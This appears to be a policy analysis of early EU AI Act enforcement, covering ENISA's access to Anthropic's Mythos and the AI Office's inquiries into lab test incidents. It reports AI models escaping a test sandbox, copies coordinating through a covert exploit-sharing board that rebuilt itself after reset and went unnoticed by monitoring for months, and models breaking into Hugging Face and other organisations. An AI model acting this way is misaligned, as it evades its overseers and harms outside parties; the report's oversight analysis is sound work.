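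In late May, after EU officials met Anthropic's leaders in San Francisco, the company offered ENISA access to Mythos. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* reported that ENISA would join Project Glasswing, whose members may use the model only for defence. But the two sides hadn't agreed on the terms. One open question was how much of the EU's systems Anthropic could see through Mythos, a reasonable concern when a foreign company's model searches them for weaknesses.

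Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) describes months of wrangling over the type and scope of access. US government restrictions on foreign users made the talks harder, and foreign institutions' access remained uncertain even after the government eased them. On 10 September, more than three months after the offer, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. Selected partners had received the same model three months earlier, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

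By then Mythos 5 was no longer the latest version. ENISA didn't get Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 two months later. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported on 11 September that ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier. Voluntary access can therefore be quick if the company wants it to be and its government doesn't object.

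There is no public sign that the AI Office got access to Mythos. ENISA could pass on what it learns, since Anthropic lets Glasswing partners share their findings with regulators. But ENISA's job is to help Europe defend its networks, so it mainly needs to know which flaws the model can find and how to repair them. The AI Office needs to know whether Anthropic has estimated the risk correctly and whether its safeguards work. To check this, it would have to measure what the model can do without safeguards and try to break the filters on the version that customers use. An agreement that allows only defensive use may not permit either test.

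### Would a formal demand have worked better?

With voluntary access, the company chooses who gets the model, which version they get and what they may do with it. AISI faced this problem too when Anthropic didn't give it Mythos 5.1. A model can also be out of date by the time negotiations end. Since August the Commission has been able to demand the version it needs and fine a company that refuses.

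The Commission had held these powers for more than five weeks when ENISA got access. The powers may have helped even if nobody mentioned them, since Anthropic knew a formal demand could follow. But the easing of the American restrictions could explain the timing equally well.

A formal demand might not have overcome those restrictions. If the US government forbids a company to give foreigners access to a model, the company risks US penalties if it complies with the Commission's demand and an EU fine if it doesn't. Testing on the company's own computers in California wouldn't necessarily help, because the testers would still be foreign. The Commission would need an agreement with the US government, or would have to restrict the model in the EU until it could test it.

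The Commission and ENISA plan to publish their blueprint for access to models with advanced cyber capabilities by the end of 2026. It should include a plan in case a company or a foreign government withdraws access, but it won't require companies to grant access. Voluntary access may be enough for a power company that wants to search its software for flaws. For its own tests, the AI Office should agree on the practical details with each provider before the next launch, including the secure connection, the version without safeguards and the names of the testers. It could then start testing within days of a formal request.

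## What has the AI Office done so far, and do the rules reach tests inside companies?

By early December 2026, the AI Office had sent formal questions to more than 30 companies. It had not publicly opened a formal proceeding, ordered a change to a model or fined anyone. Its most important inquiry concerns cyberattacks that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models carried out during the companies' tests. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such tests.

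### What happened in the tests

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. According to Aaj News' *OpenAI explains how AI models breached Hugging Face* (2026), the company was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available, and a more capable unreleased model. It had given them advanced hacking tasks and switched off some of their safeguards. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to escape their sandbox and reach the internet.

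Copies of OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test, according to Küsters in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the German think tank CEP. It draws on a talk that two OpenAI employees gave at a security conference in August. The copies had turned an internal tool for distributing software into a shared message board. When one copy found a working exploit, it posted it there for the others to use. OpenAI discovered the board, reset it and closed the flaws that had made it possible, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. The copies kept sharing exploits and eventually got into Hugging Face.

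More than 700 agents took part, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). OpenAI's monitoring system missed the coordination. Küsters reports that an unrelated outage revealed it only about two months later.

The incident affected other organisations besides Hugging Face. At the end of July, ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reported that OpenAI had found more affected organisations than it first announced, and that the models had also reached customers' systems at other AI infrastructure services. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) later added that the models had compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI promises stronger network protections, regular automated security tests, wider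 monitoring of the models' chains of thought and a more centralised response to incidents.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to attack a simulated network, but Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, had misconfigured the test and given them real internet access, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). The attacks were fairly simple and exploited weak passwords and poorly protected services.

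OpenAI's models broke through a barrier, while Claude used access that a configuration mistake had left open. The OpenAI case is more worrying as a sign of what models can do, but the Anthropic case may be easier to repeat, because any company that tests models can make a similar mistake.

### The first formal questions

Both companies told the Commission about their incidents before going public, according to officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials said on 31 July that they might follow up more formally, which they gained the power to do on 2 August.

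The AI Office probably sent its first formal requests for information on Monday 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives that date, and Mätzler's firm is likely to know because it represents model providers in the EU. Mondaq gives Saturday 29 August, but that is probably the date of the announcement, since Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that Virkkunen published a LinkedIn post about the Commission's aims that weekend. Some accounts give 26 August. There were more than 30 recipients, so the AI Office may not have sent every letter on the same day.

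There were two sets of questions, which explains why early press reports differed on what the questions covered. According to Mondaq, the set on copyright and training data went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published the required summaries and hadn't taken part in informal talks. The set on safety went to developers of some of the most advanced models, but the Commission hasn't published how many developers received it.

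The safety questions covered three subjects:

- how companies protect their models against theft and other security threats;
- how they use independent external evaluators;
- how they monitor a model's use once it is on the market.

The July incidents clearly influenced the questions about security. On 9 October, Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel that one of these questions was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

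Virkkunen overstated what the Act requires on external evaluators. ECO quotes the commissioner as saying that the Act obliges providers of very capable models to use outside experts, but the Act requires providers to evaluate their models, and one of its recitals mentions both internal and independent external testing. The Code makes outside testing the norm. The distinction matters little for OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed the Code, but Meta, which did not, could answer that its own staff had tested its model well enough.

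The letters also had an unfortunate title, "Simple request for information", which is the Omnibus's term for optional requests about AI systems. The title doesn't make a request about a model optional, but a company that didn't reply could argue that the title had misled it. The AI Office would do better to drop the word "simple".

Virkkunen said the Commission didn't send the requests to some providers because it had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). A company that received no request therefore hasn't necessarily satisfied the AI Office.

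The Commission at first refused to name the recipients. In an interview reported on 9 October by dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among those that had to answer.

### From questions to a formal case

OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the incidents. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised by Constantin. In October, according to Bloomberg, the Commission asked for more details about the incidents and asked whether the attacks had affected any organisations based in the EU.

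On Friday 6 November, the AI Office sent both companies more questions. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the office wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which incidents had happened in Europe. According to KultureGeek, the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments since then, and received their replies on 24 November.

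KultureGeek reports that each company received two requests. These could be the October and November requests, or the general questions from August and the specific ones from November. Either way, more than three months after the companies' first disclosures, the AI Office was still asking how many incidents there had been.

On 4 December, Bloomberg cited people familiar with the matter as saying that the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision might slip to January. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. Both statements can be true, because the Commission could be planning proceedings without having decided to open them. Opening proceedings wouldn't establish that either company had broken the law.

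The companies have kept releasing new models during the inquiry. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, ten days after the first requests probably went out. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three days after the AI Office sent its additional questions.

Timing is another difficulty for the Commission. Both companies disclosed their incidents before its power to impose fines began on 2 August, so they would probably argue that it can't fine them for earlier conduct. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found a failure that continued after that date, such as inadequate security or an incomplete answer to one of its requests.

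### When must a company report an incident?

Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code turns this into deadlines that depend on the harm:

| Harm that the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
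| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The company must send an update at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

If these rules apply to the attack on Hugging Face, the five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches applies. If OpenAI realised on 16 July that its models were responsible, its first report would have been due by 21 July, the day it went public about the attack. If it reported that day, the first update would have been due by 18 August. If it resolved the incident on 31 August, the final report would have been due by 30 October. The two-day deadline would apply only if the attack had seriously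 and irreversibly disrupted something like a power grid or a hospital network.

Companies have ten days to report a death, longer than they have for a hacked server, perhaps because it often takes longer to work out whether a model played a part. But if cases in an epidemic double every three days, 20 cases become about 200 in ten days. A company that suspects its model helped someone release a pathogen should therefore report it immediately, and the Act's phrase "without undue delay" arguably requires that whatever the Code's deadline.

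The larger weakness is that the reporting period doesn't start until the company knows about the incident. A company with poor monitoring can therefore report very late without missing a deadline. OpenAI's models, for example, coordinated for about two months before anyone noticed. But Article 55 also requires providers to keep track of serious incidents, and a company that barely looks for them is arguably breaking that duty. So the AI Office should ask when a company could reasonably have noticed an incident, as well as when it did.

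In Lisbon, Virkkunen said that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents to the AI Office, but that the office still lacked an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. She added that other companies had also had incidents, and that companies sometimes don't know what their own AI agents are doing.

The remark doesn't show that anyone broke the reporting rules. A company may not have known about an incident, may not have considered it serious enough to report, or may have believed it had no duty to report an incident during a test.

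### The argument that tests before release are exempt

Article 2(8) of the Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. Küsters concludes that the Hugging Face incident probably falls outside the reporting duty, because the model was unreleased and the test was internal. On this reading, the duties in Article 55 apply only to models that providers have placed on the market.

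The definition of a general-purpose AI model supports this view. It excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they are placed on the market (quoted in Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). An unreleased research model may therefore not count as a general-purpose model, in which case Article 55 would not apply to it.

Fairness also matters, because a company should be able to tell in advance what could lead to a large fine. A court might well refuse to uphold a fine for an activity that an article of the Act appears to exempt in plain words.

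Many people who think the law exempts testing are unhappy about it. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, said the rules don't apply to research, development or testing. Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026) quotes their complaint that this leaves Europeans at the mercy of dangerous experiments. Küsters also wants the gap closed. Constantin reports that lawyers also say the exemption puts testing out of the AI Office's reach.

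### The argument that the Act already covers them

Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the "development" of a model, as well as from its sale and use. This suggests that the duty covers risks before release, since the word "development" would otherwise add little. A company could argue that the word refers only to mistakes during training that make the released model dangerous. But the duty to notify the Commission of a planned model can also arise long before release, so at least some of the law's requirements apply to unreleased models.

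The Code goes further, with commitments that expressly cover a model's entire life, including development. Virkkunen told Reuters that the Act itself covers these models' whole life cycle, according to Cointelegraph's *La responsabile tecnologica dell’UE afferma che il blocco può gestire i rischi*.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code, so they can't plausibly claim that this surprised them. But the Commission says the Code creates no obligations beyond those in the Act, so the Code can't make a test illegal if Article 2(8) exempts it. The Commission would have to show that the Code correctly describes what Article 55 already requires.

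The Commission also makes a narrower argument. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier says in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* that the law applies from the testing phase if a provider loses control in a way that affects the EU's internal market. The exemption seems meant to let people experiment without following rules written for finished products. The Commission's argument fits that purpose, because Hugging Face hadn't agreed to take part in an experiment.

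Whether Article 2(8) exempts an activity depends on when it takes place, not on its consequences. The article doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as testing an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. Both companies meant their models to stay inside a simulation, so an accidental escape fits the definition poorly.

Regnier's argument also requires an effect in the EU, which is presumably why the AI Office keeps asking which incidents happened in Europe. The attack may have affected European developers who use Hugging Face, but a break-in at an American company doesn't automatically affect the EU market.

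According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. The Commission would then not have to settle whether the attack itself was part of a test, because the failure would be in what the company did beforehand. A court would still have to accept that Article 55 applied at that stage.

### Does it matter that a model was already on sale?

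The exemption covers only what happens before a model reaches the market. GPT-5.6 Sol was publicly available when OpenAI tested it. If it was also available in the EU, the exemption did not cover that test.

OpenAI could answer that customers never had the version with reduced safeguards, but this answer is weak because the Commission treats all versions from one large training run as the same model. The Code also calls for companies to test versions with few safeguards, so such a test is part of managing the risk of the model on sale.

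OpenAI says in its August account that an "internal-only research model" was the main driver of the incident. It describes the model as comparable in scale to Sol but doesn't say whether the two came from the same training run, which the AI Office can find out by asking OpenAI. If they did, the Commission could treat the research model as already on the market.

Treating the two as one model could also help OpenAI. If a model from the same training run had been on the EU market before 2 August 2025, the company would have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office therefore needs the history of the training run as well as both models' release dates.

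The same questions arise for the Claude models in Anthropic's tests. Which rules apply depends on the model's history and on what the company uses it for:

| What the company is testing or using | Does the exemption apply? |
|---|---|
| A model already on sale in the EU | No, on the natural reading |
| An unreleased version from the same training run | Probably not, if a court accepts the Commission's definition of a model |
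| A new model from a separate run, which the company plans to sell | Disputed |
| A model that staff use for their work but customers never get | It depends on whether the Act treats that use as putting it into service |
| A model made and used only for scientific research | Yes, under a separate exemption |

Internal use may become the most important of these. A company can use its best unreleased model to write software or train the next model, sometimes for months. Pistillo, of the model-testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that the Act may cover this. Under recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. On this argument, the model could lose its exemption even if no customer has used it.

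Pistillo acknowledges the question is open. The same recital says the duties shouldn't apply to purely internal processes that aren't essential for a product or service and don't affect people's rights. An AI system also needs a link to the EU for the rules to apply. Apollo Research suggests that European staff using the output of a system that runs abroad could be one such link, but a team working only in California might not provide one.

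The separate exemption for scientific research covers only models that a company develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Pistillo compares it with the EU's chemicals law, which distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at making products. Under that law, scientific research must take place under controlled conditions and use less than a tonne of a substance a year.

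By analogy with chemicals law, a test that spreads to strangers' computers wouldn't count as scientific research, and neither would large-scale work on next year's product. The comparison is useful, but a court could reject it because chemicals law doesn't define the terms of the AI Act.

The Commission should build its case around GPT-5.6 Sol if it can. It could ask whether OpenAI had adequate security and properly assessed the risk that a model it was selling would break out of a test and attack other organisations. A court could decide that case without ruling on every experiment an AI company runs. A case based only on the research model would be much riskier, and losing it could make other companies less willing to report accidents in their tests.

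Even a win on GPT-5.6 Sol would leave a gap for new models. Before release, companies often run the most dangerous tests, in biology as much as in hacking, on versions with the fewest safeguards. Küsters notes that independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on commercial ones, and wants the Commission to clarify how companies should report incidents in pre-release tests. The Commission could do this through the Code or in guidance. Signatories would have little reason to refuse, since OpenAI and Anthropic have already told the Commission about such incidents. The EU would probably have to amend the Act to bind other companies reliably.

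### Pressure from Washington

A formal case against two of America's most prominent AI companies could also lead to a trade dispute. In July, the Commission announced that it would fine Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, a separate EU law on large technology platforms. Soares reports that President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". According to The Next Web, he also threatened "substantial" tariffs.

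This pressure may be working. An unnamed EU official told AFP that the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because Europe depends on American technology. One official's remark doesn't establish a policy, and the Commission was still planning proceedings in December. But the AI Office is part of the Commission, which also negotiates trade with Washington, so the same institution has to weigh the risk of new tariffs and decide whether to fine OpenAI.

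The Commission also wants the companies' cooperation. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, has proposed talks with the leading AI companies about pacing the technology's development. Companies might be less open in such talks if anything they said could become evidence against them.

On the other hand, Virkkunen notes that several US states are investigating too. This makes it harder to present a European case as an attack on American business. The victims also include Hugging Face, an American company.

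### Calls for action, and for delay

Before enforcement began, researchers and civil-society organisations wrote to von der Leyen and Virkkunen, urging them to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". They argued that the rules would lose credibility if the Commission never imposed penalties when appropriate. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The six months end in early February 2027, so proceedings opened in December or January would still fall within them.

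Touzet wants the AI Office to focus on the few companies with the most capable models. She suggests it could start with cyber risks, but warns against neglecting biological risks just because there has been no visible "warning shot". Virkkunen told dpa that current risks are mainly in cybersecurity and that biological weapons could be a more serious danger in future. The AI Office's published questions also put cyber risks first. They deal with incidents that have already happened, and none of the questions is known to be specifically about biological weapons, although those about external evaluators are relevant to every risk.

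That order makes sense for choosing a first case, because a real break-in leaves evidence, but it makes less sense for deciding what to monitor. A biological attack might be the first public sign that a company's safeguards were inadequate, and the AI Office would then be too late to prevent it.

In July 2025, more than 45 companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral AI, asked the Commission to postpone the Act by two years. They complained that the guidelines were unclear and that the unfinished Code went beyond the law. Regnier replied that there would be "no pause", according to The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025), and the Commission kept to its timetable for models.

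The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology companies, instead complained that Europe had responded to the Hugging Face attack with "silence". Small companies have good reason to want enforcement because they depend on other companies' models and can do little to make them safer. They may also be easier targets, since Claude broke into three organisations by exploiting little more than weak passwords and badly protected services.
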